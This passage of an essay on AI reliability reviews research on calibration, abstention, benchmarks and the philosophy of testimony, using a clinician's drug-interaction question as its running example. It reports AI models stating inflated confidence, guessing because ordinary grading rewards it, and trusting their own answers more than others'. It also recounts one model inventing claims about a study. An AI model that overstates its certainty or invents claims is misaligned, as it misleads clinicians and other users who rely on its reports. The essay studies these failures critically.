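An agent may also settle on one reading of a question early and let it guide every later search. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this inside Llama-3.1-70B. They ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions, with some randomness in its choices, and compared the model's internal activity across the ten runs at the fourth step. Each step consists of a thought, an action such as a search, and the result.

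When the internal activity was more alike across runs, the runs later varied less in length (correlation −0.35), and the researchers found the same pattern in two other models. Similarity in the text the runs had retrieved may explain this. It was more strongly correlated with lower variation in length (−0.63), and once the researchers controlled for it, the internal activity predicted nothing further. On hard questions, there was no association between activity and length even before this adjustment.

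Stability also did not indicate that the agent was right. On 62 questions the agent was nearly always right, and on 21 it was nearly always wrong but tended to repeat one answer. Its internal activity was about equally consistent in both groups. A clinician who asks a model the same question ten times and gets ten yeses has learned that its answer is stable, but the model may have made the same mistake ten times.

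Mehta and Datta also told the agent partway through to commit to a strategy. Its runs then varied 28% less than when they added filler text of the same length, but it was no more accurate. They admit that they never saw an agent reject a correction it should have accepted, which would make early commitment premature. One could test for this directly by giving an agent contrary evidence at different steps and checking whether the evidence had less effect when it came later.

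### Invented evidence

Extra information in a prompt may not be evidence about the question. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve leading models questions such as whether a share would close higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. The models could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could know. They gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators.

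Aggarwal then tested whether the figures on the panel had to be true to raise the answer rate. With a small panel of real figures, which he sometimes describes as no panel, the models answered 24.5% of the time. A full panel of real figures raised this to 37.6%. The rate was 38.3% when he replaced the six technical indicators with values from an earlier date, and 36.8% when he replaced every number on the panel. The figures did have to seem relevant, since a panel about a different company had almost no such effect in the original experiment.

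The models had no way to spot the invented figures, so it was reasonable to treat them like real ones, but neither set was a reason to make a prediction, because neither could help predict the outcome. Individual models also differed widely from the averages. Three Claude models account for most of the increase, while four models never answered and three nearly always did, whatever they were shown. One of the four that never answered mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software couldn't read.

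Aggarwal also counts a model as failing to hold back when it says the chance of a rise is 52%, which is a sensible reply to an unpredictable question. When he counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the failure rate with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. So most of the models that answered still expressed considerable doubt, though their predictions were slightly worse than saying 50% every time.

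The models apparently could often judge that the evidence was useless, but didn't do so unless prompted. When he instructed them to decide first whether the question was knowable, they called it unknowable 90% of the time with the full panel, and after doing so they almost never answered. This instruction cut the overall rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, while telling them to be thorough and diligent only reduced it to 47.6%.

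### Training a small model to hold back

Aggarwal also trained a small model, with 3 billion weights, to make this judgement without a prompt. He used 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Some of the unknowable cases included a panel of useless indicators. He paired these with cases in which a similar panel did settle the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw a panel.

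On the original 40 share-price cases, the trained model never gave a prediction, with or without the panel. It still answered every matched question that the figures settled, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. It also declined to say what number a covered die was showing, but worked out whether an alarm set to go off in 25 minutes would ring before the hour, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse questions about the future.

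The training didn't eliminate every bad response. When shown two past prices, the model asked to search the web in 27 of the 40 cases, though no search could reveal next week's price. This is a clearer example of pointless searching than the agent that hesitated over Jack Dee. A second round of training reduced these requests to one.

The restraint also depended on the reply format. When the required format left no room for reasoning, the model lost most of its ability to distinguish knowable questions from unknowable ones in some training runs. It usually asked for a pointless search instead of making a prediction. But one model that Aggarwal trained on a slightly smaller set of cases made a prediction on all 48 unknowable questions about cryptocurrency and the weather. Its accuracy on answerable questions also fell. As with the coin tosses, small models judged their evidence better when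 they could write something down first.

More evidence could not have answered any of Aggarwal's share-price questions, but it could probably answer the clinician's, so a model that learned only to decline would serve her badly. To serve her well, a model would need to tell apart questions nobody can answer, questions it could answer after a search, and questions it can already answer.

### Does low confidence make a model decline?

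A model might decline to answer because it is unsure, or because the question resembles others that it learned to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen option, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

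GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first round predicted when it would abstain far better than did a question's difficulty, its topic, or how easy it was to find relevant text. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The prompt had encouraged caution with a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

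GPT-4o's frequent abstentions improved its accuracy only a little. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and 69.1% of those it answered when it could abstain. It therefore declined many questions that it would have got right.

To test whether confidence affects whether a model abstains, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They first measured how its activity differed between 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 where that preference was weak. Adding this difference to its activity on new questions made it more confident, and subtracting it made it less confident. The model abstained 28.2% of the time with no change, 66.5% with the largest subtraction, and 7.0% with the largest addition.

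This is weaker evidence than it seems that confidence causes Gemma to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions partly by the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added may contain a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. They calculated that about two-thirds of the effect came from probability moving between the abstain option and the four answers, but Gemma always picked the most probable option, so that movement would change how often it abstained almost by definition. The first experiment is more convincing on this point because it measured confidence before abstaining was an option.

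The models' stated confidence also helped predict when they would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for output probabilities. But stated confidence was worse than output probabilities at predicting whether an answer was right. A model can therefore abstain because of the less informative of two signals it has.

Confidence also doesn't measure how much evidence a model has. A model that abstains only when its confidence is low will answer when it is 97% confident, whether that figure comes from thirty patients or thirty thousand. It would need another signal to detect that its evidence was thin.

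### Searching harder when errors cost more

In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%. Raising the threshold made the models abstain more. This is similar to raising the penalty for a wrong answer. If someone gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 9 for a wrong one, it makes sense for them to answer only when their confidence is above 90%.

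The models didn't apply the instructed confidence levels accurately. GPT-4o was too cautious, abstaining half the time when it was 80% confident and the instructed level was only 46%. Following a stated level is also easier than choosing one, which would require a model to infer that a question about a patient calls for a higher level than a pub quiz question. The prompt described abstaining as asking a better-informed model for advice, but the models received no advice and faced no penalty for asking, so the experiment can't show whether they would search sensibly.

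Li, Chen and colleagues, who also ran the coin study, went further in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) by attaching prices to a decision about evidence. They showed models a series of observations that mostly fitted a simple rule. The few that didn't fit could be noise, isolated exceptions or signs of a more complicated rule. The model could carry on as before, note an exception, wait for another observation, or pay to start using the more complicated rule.

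The right choice depends on more than which explanation is most probable. In one case, the complicated rule had a 71% chance of being true, but waiting was still best when the next observation would help distinguish the rule from an exception. When every explanation predicted the same next observation, waiting had no value and it was best to adopt the rule at once. With the same evidence but a high enough penalty for adopting the rule, it was best to note an exception.

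Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters handled this badly. Given only the observations, they made the same choice whatever the price, even when their predictions had begun to shift towards the complicated rule. When Li and colleagues told them how much they would gain by switching, they responded to the gain but largely ignored the price and the number of rounds left. Three models that could reason at length weighed all three factors in about the right proportions. One of them also finished its reasoning when it wasn't told the gain, but it failed to estimate the gain itself.

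These prices were for using a better rule, not for making a mistake. Far larger models might also do better. None of these experiments varied how serious an error would be and counted how often a model searched. A hospital could run this test by asking a model about the same drugs in a quiz and in a prescription for a patient at risk of bleeding. It should also check whether any extra searches are for drugs whose guidance may have changed.

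## How well does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

The clinician's model gave 97% confidence that the two drugs are safe together. Nobody can check that figure from this answer alone, because the answer is either right or wrong. A hospital would have to collect many answers that the model gave with about 97% confidence and count how many were right. If about 97% were, the model is well calibrated at that level of confidence.

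### Calibration error and the Brier score

To calculate a model's expected calibration error, researchers sort its answers into groups by stated confidence. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, then average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It gives another 40 at 70% and gets 28 right, which is exactly 70%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the calibration error is

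0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out if they fall in the same group, so the result depends partly on how wide the groups are.

The Brier score compares stated confidence with accuracy without sorting answers into groups. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. At 97% confidence, a right answer scores 0.0009 and a wrong one scores 0.9409. A model that gives two answers at 97% confidence and gets one right therefore scores about 0.47.

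A model can't expect to improve its Brier score by misstating its confidence. If its chance of being right is q and it states p, its average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when p = q. But the penalty for exaggerating can be small. A model that is right 82% of the time and always states 98% scores about 0.173, compared with 0.148 if it stated 82%. Most of its score comes from its wrong answers, so a ranking by Brier score is partly a ranking by accuracy.

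### A calibrated model can be uninformative

The model that answered yes for all 2,000 pairs in the hospital's audit was right 98% of the time. If it had also stated 98% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score a very good 0.02. But its confidence would have been the same for the 40 dangerous pairs as for the 1,960 safe ones.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, make this point about any model that always states its overall accuracy. They therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a model states higher confidence for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model scores 1, and the model that always states 98% scores 0.5, the same as chance.

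Calibration also depends on which questions we count, so the generality problem applies here too. The earlier model got 90% of pharmacology questions right but only 60% of those about rare pairs. If it always stated 90% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated on pharmacology overall but 30 points too confident about rare pairs.

### Confidence Bench

Using the Brier score, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They keep the questions private so that models can't train on them. There are 50 of each type:

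- Spatial questions, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- Calculations in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
- Word lookups, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* book.
- "Unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that it was right. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute for each question.

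| | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
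| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the top two models have the same Brier score to three decimal places. Comparing models of similar accuracy makes the point better. The volunteer, GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all got about 70% right, yet their Brier scores ranged from 0.105 to 0.213. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of five models that scored worse than the honest guesser.

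GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning to 0.117 with standard reasoning, but high reasoning brought no further gain. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that larger models consistently scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. However, GPT-5 with low reasoning scored worse than both GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini.

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that. Some of these questions were probably guessable, for instance by someone who knew the colour of most kiosks in Madrid, though the volunteer got only 28% of them right. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence safer than overconfidence in most uses, but it can still do harm. If the clinician needs 99% confidence because the patient risks a bleed, a model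 that states 90% when it is right 99% of the time will lead her to withhold a useful drug.

With only 200 questions and one human, the benchmark gives a rough comparison, and developers have since released newer models.

### Confidence changes less than difficulty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

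The researchers designed one question set, LifeEval, to vary only in difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model predicts their age at death and states the chance that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual chance. The models put their chance of being within one year at 34.2% on average, while the actual chance was 9.6%.

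Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this set. They stated an average confidence of 53.5% and were right 54.2% of the time, while the ordinary chat models stated 66.5% and were right 52.8% of the time. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the general pattern is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy. If a harder question lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points but confidence by only 20, the model becomes more overconfident. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) also found widespread overconfidence when models filled gaps in formal proofs. The stated figure is therefore likely to be least reliable when the clinician asks about a rare pair of drugs.

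### An audit of answers against evidence

These tests don't require a model to find its evidence in documents, but the main test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) does. Sánchez built a "data room" of invented financial documents and wrote 41 questions that each require a model to link facts from several of them. One asks, in effect, whether a fund may add to an investment, and the answer depends on the rules in force that day and the fund's current value. Six leading models searched the files and gave an answer, a confidence figure and a list of the files they relied on. Each model attempted every question three times with only the relevant files and three times with those files mixed in with the rest. Sánchez also gave most of the models a simpler quiz about reading charts.

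The table compares stated confidence with accuracy for two of the models. It leaves out four buried-file answers for which Claude Fable 5 gave no confidence figure.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol: stated | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Claude Fable 5: stated | Claude Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart quiz | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Relevant files only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| All files | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

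GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence throughout, which matched its accuracy on the charts but was far too high for the data room. When given only the relevant files, it stated 90% to 100% confidence in all 123 answers. When given the full set of files, it stated confidence below 90% in only five answers, four of which were wrong.

Claude Fable 5's average confidence didn't follow the difficulty of the test either, but its individual confidence figures were more informative. With only the relevant files, it was right on 94.8% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence and 65% of those it put in the eighties. Sánchez describes it as close to calibrated in this condition, but bases this on the top group alone. Across all its answers, its calibration error was about 0.05, compared with 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the evidence was buried, the error rose to about 0.10 for Fable and 0.19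 for Sol.

Some of these errors may be grading mistakes. Sánchez's software marked correct answers wrong if they used an unlisted form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". A more flexible matcher changed 46 verdicts across all six models, which would add about three points to each model's accuracy if the changes were evenly spread. That is too little to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of nearly 16 points. Another of his results depends more on the grading. When the evidence was buried, the six models stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers, but this share falls to about half under a provisional regrading.

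Sánchez concludes that people who must sign for a decision need "receipts" rather than confidence figures. A receipt links a particular statement to a passage that someone else can check. A citation may not qualify, since the cited passage may not support the statement. While helping him prepare the paper, Claude Fable 5 gave him accurate tables of results and three invented claims about how the study worked, all in the same tone. He found the inventions by checking the files. Though only one incident, it shows why a single confidence figure for a long answer is of limited use. Sánchez's scores don't measure whether the files the models listed supported their answers, so he argues for receipts without testing how often models can supply them.

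### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked each model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

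When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, they were on average 18 points more confident in an answer presented as their own. When they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, the gap averaged 27 points. It reached 46 points for one model, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 26%.

The models' calibration improved when the answer was presented as the user's own. The clinician could do the same by pasting the model's "yes" into a new conversation as her own suggestion, though she might gain less than the experiment suggests. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, and three were always wrong, so almost anything that lowered the models' confidence would have improved their calibration.

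A warning in the prompt can also improve calibration. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, told models that they had been consistently overconfident and asked them to argue both sides before answering. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether texts were faithful to their sources, this prompt reduced its calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. But those models were given the evidence, and the same warning could worsen the calibration of an underconfident model.

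### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant worsens calibration. They measured confidence using output probabilities and compared six base models with their chat versions. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models start out well calibrated. If a base model's probabilities were consistently too high, scaling them down would improve its predictions, and training would normally have made that adjustment already. But a calibrated base model will still make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays, which are more arbitrary than drug interactions,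 follow no pattern that it could learn.

Later training could teach models to answer "I don't know" when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". OpenAI's plainer account of the argument, *Why language models hallucinate*, uses the example of a stranger's birthday. Guessing 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers only as right or wrong.

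Their remedy is to choose a confidence level t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and still give 0 for "I don't know". The clinician's choice about prescribing has the same form, and she should prescribe only if the probability that the drugs are safe is above L/(G + L). With a gain G of 1 and a loss L of t/(1 − t), that threshold is

[t/(1 − t)] / [1 + t/(1 − t)] = t,

so a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, although the paper gives 2.

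Kalai and colleagues want each question to include the confidence threshold t, because the harm of an error depends on who is asking. They also want the best-known benchmarks to adopt the rule, because developers could ignore a separate test of honesty.

The argument better explains why a model answers when it should decline than why it claims to be 97% sure. Ordinary grading ignores stated confidence, so a model could guess, truthfully say it was 30% sure, and score the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a more direct explanation for inflated figures. The reward models that score replies during training tend to give confident ones higher scores, whether or not they are right.

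### Training for honest confidence

Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this by subtracting a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 97% earns −0.94, while a wrong answer at 10% earns only −0.01.

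A model gains nothing by giving answers it is sure are wrong and stating 0% confidence, even though this avoids any penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly states p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². A more probable answer therefore earns more on average, and one that is certainly wrong earns nothing.

This reward can correct a model's average confidence without making its confidence in individual answers more informative. Wang and colleagues used it to train a model with 8 billion weights. Calibration error fell, but the model's confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

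Wang and colleagues attribute this to the confidence figures that such models give at the start of training, fewer than 5% of which are below 50%. This sort of training can reward only figures that a model produces, so they first trained the model on examples with a wide range of confidence figures. If it had solved a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the target was 80% for its right answers and 30% for its wrong ones, which averages out at its success rate of 60%. This extra stage improved calibration and discrimination with all five training methods tested, with similar accuracy. This stage depends on software that can mark thousands of answers, which is much easier for mathematics than for patients' reactions to drugs.

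### How many correct answers support 99.9%?

A hospital that wanted very high reliability would need a large test even if the model made no mistakes. If the model's true error rate is e, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, we can rule out any error rate that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest rate that we can't rule out satisfies

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05.

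Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) ≈ −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e is about 3/n.

If a wrong answer risks a rash, a clinician may need the model to be right 80% of the time when it says yes, and 14 correct answers in a row are enough to support that. If a wrong answer risks a bleed and she needs 99%, it takes about 300 correct answers in a row. Supporting 99.9% takes about 3,000, or roughly 4,750 answers if one of them is wrong. Even if a model had answered all 41 of Sánchez's questions correctly, that would have supported only about 93% reliability. Asking each question three times doesn't give 123 independent trials, because a model that misreads a question once is likely to misread it again.

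The trials must also be of the relevant kind. To show that the model catches 99.9% of dangerous pairs, the hospital needs to test it on dangerous pairs, and only 40 of the 2,000 pairs in its earlier audit were dangerous. At that rate, it would have to check 150,000 ordinary questions to find 3,000 dangerous pairs. That would take three years at 50,000 questions a year, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. The hospital could instead take known dangerous pairs from a reference book. But the model has probably read about those, so its record on them may be little evidence of whether it would catch a danger that a regulator announced last month.

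### What calibration adds to justification

A well-calibrated model can still be unreliable. If a model states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, its confidence is exactly right, but few reliabilists would consider its answers justified. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, answered about 97% of the chart quiz correctly even though it understated its accuracy. Calibration supports a separate claim, that an answer has a certain chance of being right. A reliabilist can accept that claim as justified if the model's stated confidence is accurate for questions of the relevant kind.

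Evidentialists will ask whether the confidence figure fits the evidence in the particular case. Suppose the model that answers yes with 98% confidence for every pair has learned a clear warning about one of them. Its 98% for that pair doesn't fit the evidence it has, if a model can have evidence at all, and its good calibration over the other 1,999 pairs doesn't make up for this.

The model's yes can therefore be justified even if its stated 97% confidence is not. If the model is right about 90% of pairs like the clinician's, a reliabilist might accept the yes but reject the 97%. The difference would matter little if the worst risk were a rash, because she would then need only an 80% chance that the answer is right.

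## When is a person justified in relying on such an answer?

Even if the model's yes is justified, the clinician needs her own reason to believe it. The answer reads like a pharmacist's, and she would probably have taken a pharmacist's word for it. But it comes from a machine, like the reading on a blood-pressure monitor, which she would have trusted because someone had tested the monitor.

### Taking the model's word

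Philosophers use "testimony" for the statements through which we learn things from other people. A pharmacist who tells the clinician that two drugs are safe together intends her to believe it and vouches for it. The clinician can ask why and can complain if the pharmacist was careless. The pharmacist therefore has a reason to hold back when she is unsure, so the clinician has some reason to believe the pharmacist when she does answer.

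Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate, and he presumes that current models have no intentions. He suggests reasoning about a model as if it were a human witness, without claiming that it is one, much as scientists reason from analogies. This works when the model and the witness are alike in the relevant way. For example, a source with a good record on questions about drugs deserves more belief than one with a poor record, whether it is a person or a program. The analogy misleads us when our trust in people depends on what they would lose by being wrong, such as a professional licence, which a model doesn't have.

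People also don't believe everything they hear. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, calculates how much this filtering could help. Suppose that a fraction a of a model's answers are true. The user can tell whether an answer is true with probability b, and she believes only those she judges to be true. The share of her resulting beliefs that are true is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

If 60% of the answers are true and she judges 90% of them correctly, about 93% of the answers she believes will be true. If she judges no better than a coin toss, the figure stays at 60%.

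Iizuka warns that we don't know whether a model's false statements show signs of being false, as people's sometimes do. Judging them usually takes knowledge of the subject. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, report that in early 2023 ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815. Anyone who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 would spot the mistake. That model is long out of date, but a clinician who knows little about two drugs would still find a wrong "yes" to a question about them hard to detect.

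### Reading the model as an instrument

We can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it doesn't vouch for anything. On Iizuka's account, this requires that the instrument's output depend on the world in a constant way, which Iizuka calls stability. We must also believe this for good reason and have a reliable way of turning the reading into a belief. For example, the owner of a clock that is always ten minutes fast can still tell the time from it.

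Some users already treat models this way. Iizuka noticed that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with an unsuitable word, such as one for losing a lawsuit. Someone who knows about this recurring error can replace the word and get a good translation. Likewise, the clinician could read the model's "97%" on a rare pair as 60%, the figure the hospital's audit found. Iizuka points out that such patterns are easier to discover in chatbots than in people, because users can readily ask a chatbot the same question many times, and millions of them can share what they find.

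But this account doesn't fit a model well either. The fast clock is wrong by the same amount all day, while a model can be right about one pair of drugs and wrong about the next, with no sign of which answer is wrong. Its answer may change when someone rewords the question, and the vendor can replace the model. We validate a thermometer by comparing it with known temperatures across its range. Nobody can check a chatbot this way on every question it might receive, but a hospital can check it on a particular kind of question, such as whether two commonly prescribed drugs interact.

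Iizuka doesn't classify chatbots as either witnesses or instruments. We treat the model as a witness if we take its answer at face value, and as an instrument if we don't. In both cases, the clinician needs evidence of how often the model is right when it answers yes for pairs like hers.

### The user is part of the process

Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that evidence about the model alone isn't enough to justify relying on its output. They want to amend computational reliabilism, the view that an algorithm's reliability justifies belief in its output. Their main example is a rescue robot that police might send into a suspected bomb laboratory. Suppose its screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be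 more careful. Because a user's belief depends partly on how they interpret the label, the same label can lead to reliable beliefs in one user and unreliable beliefs in another.

By Iizuka's formula, a pharmacist who can judge most of the model's answers correctly will end up with far more accurate beliefs than a clinician who can't judge them at all.

Schmidt and Blatt also hold that the more moral harm errors would do, the more often a process must produce true beliefs to count as reliable. This is a form of pragmatic encroachment, but even a purist could agree that the clinician should demand a better record before she acts.

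They also require whoever assesses the system to be able to state and defend her reasons for thinking it reliable, and to have fuller reasons when the stakes are higher. A strict externalist would drop this requirement. But the clinician is trying to decide whether to rely on the model, and she can't base that decision on facts she doesn't have.

Few users could collect these reasons themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to test systems together with the people who use them. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, how they interact, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Certification would also cover users' training. The robot's radiation map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so an officer in a contaminated laboratory has to know that it may miss other sources.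 A hospital could similarly tell its clinicians which drugs its audit covered. But a certificate applies only to the version the certifier tested.

### What professionals and hospitals owe

Hila thinks that knowing something requires understanding why it is true or, failing that, consistently evaluating how reliable one's sources are. People have a duty to apply these standards within their own areas of competence. The clinician should therefore take more care with her question than a patient who asks it out of curiosity.

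The limits of her domain aren't obvious. Prescribing is her job, but working out which enzyme clears each drug may be the pharmacist's. She could reasonably meet Hila's standard by knowing enough to recognise a risky combination and by evaluating whatever source she then consults. She would not meet it just by finding the model's answer plausible.

The hospital is in a better position to evaluate the model because it can check hundreds of answers. It should report the results separately for safe and dangerous drug pairs, and repeat the audit when the vendor changes the model. Hila worries that reliance on models erodes understanding. If none of the hospital's staff could work out a drug interaction without the model, nobody there could audit the model either, so the hospital should also make sure that some of its pharmacists keep practising working out interactions themselves.

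In an opinion piece about legal work, the barristers' chambers No5 argues that a system's average accuracy doesn't show whether the answer in front of you is sound. This objection is too broad, because it applies equally to pharmacists and blood tests. No5 also argues that clients pay for a reasoned judgement that their lawyer can explain and defend. Likewise, if the patient bleeds, the clinician may have to explain why she thought the drugs were safe for him. A bare yes doesn't give her those reasons, and she can't supply them by saying that the model is usually right.

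### Relying on experts we cannot check

A defender of relying on the model will reply that we all depend on people we can't check. Marchal and colleagues cite the philosopher John Hardwig's point that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject. The clinician has not repeated the trials behind the drugs she prescribes. If she may believe a pharmacist whose reasoning she can't follow, it is hard to see why she may not believe a model with an equally good record.

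In 2001, Goldman listed ways a layperson can assess an expert: how well the expert argues, whether other experts agree, how highly they rate the expert, the expert's track record, and any interests or biases. Heersmink and colleagues think these are harder to apply to chatbots. Users who don't know what a model learned from can't tell which biases it picked up, or whether its good exam results carry over to other subjects. Other experts can't help much either, because none of them understands these models well enough to vouch for their answers in general. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod calls this an "epistemic responsibility gap".

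The objection about track records is less serious than it seems. A hospital can score a model's answers about drugs without knowing anything about its training data, and the hospital may have no comparable score for its own pharmacists. Marchal and colleagues also want trust in AI to depend partly on demonstrable competence.

The comparison with experts therefore holds when the model has a good record on the relevant kind of question. Without such a record, the pharmacist is usually the safer source. We can infer more from her qualifications about what she can do across her subject, because we have long experience of which skills tend to go together in people. We have much less such experience with models, and we know they can do well on common drugs and badly on rare ones.

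### How citations and expressions of doubt affect people

An answer with citations looks easier to check. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked 4,927 participants, chosen to represent American adults, to rate answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions about public affairs. Reference links increased participants' trust, and broken or invented links increased it as much as working ones. However, the effect was significant for only three of the nine questions, and not for those about healthcare and vaccine schedules, so the result may not carry over to medical questions.

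In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ten questions of their own on a website that answered using GPT-4. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some, the citations were web addresses taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust, though less than valid ones did, and five citations had no more effect than one.

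Participants checked citations for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them, and that includes people who only moved the mouse over a citation to see the address. When people checked random citations, they rated their trust in the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, which isn't significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. People who checked also gave lower ratings in general, but perhaps they checked because they already had doubts.

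Showing a model's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more discerning. Li and Aral used orange to highlight passages where the model had low confidence, and in some answers also used green for high-confidence passages. Both versions reduced trust, though orange alone reduced it more. People also clicked less on highlighted answers and spent less time on them, so the highlighting didn't encourage them to investigate.

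Stating the doubt in words may work better. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz questions with chatbot answers, half of which were wrong. When an answer began "I'm not sure", participants opened its source 70% of the time, compared with 30% otherwise. After opening a source, they accepted 58% of answers if the source matched the answer and 16% if it was unrelated.

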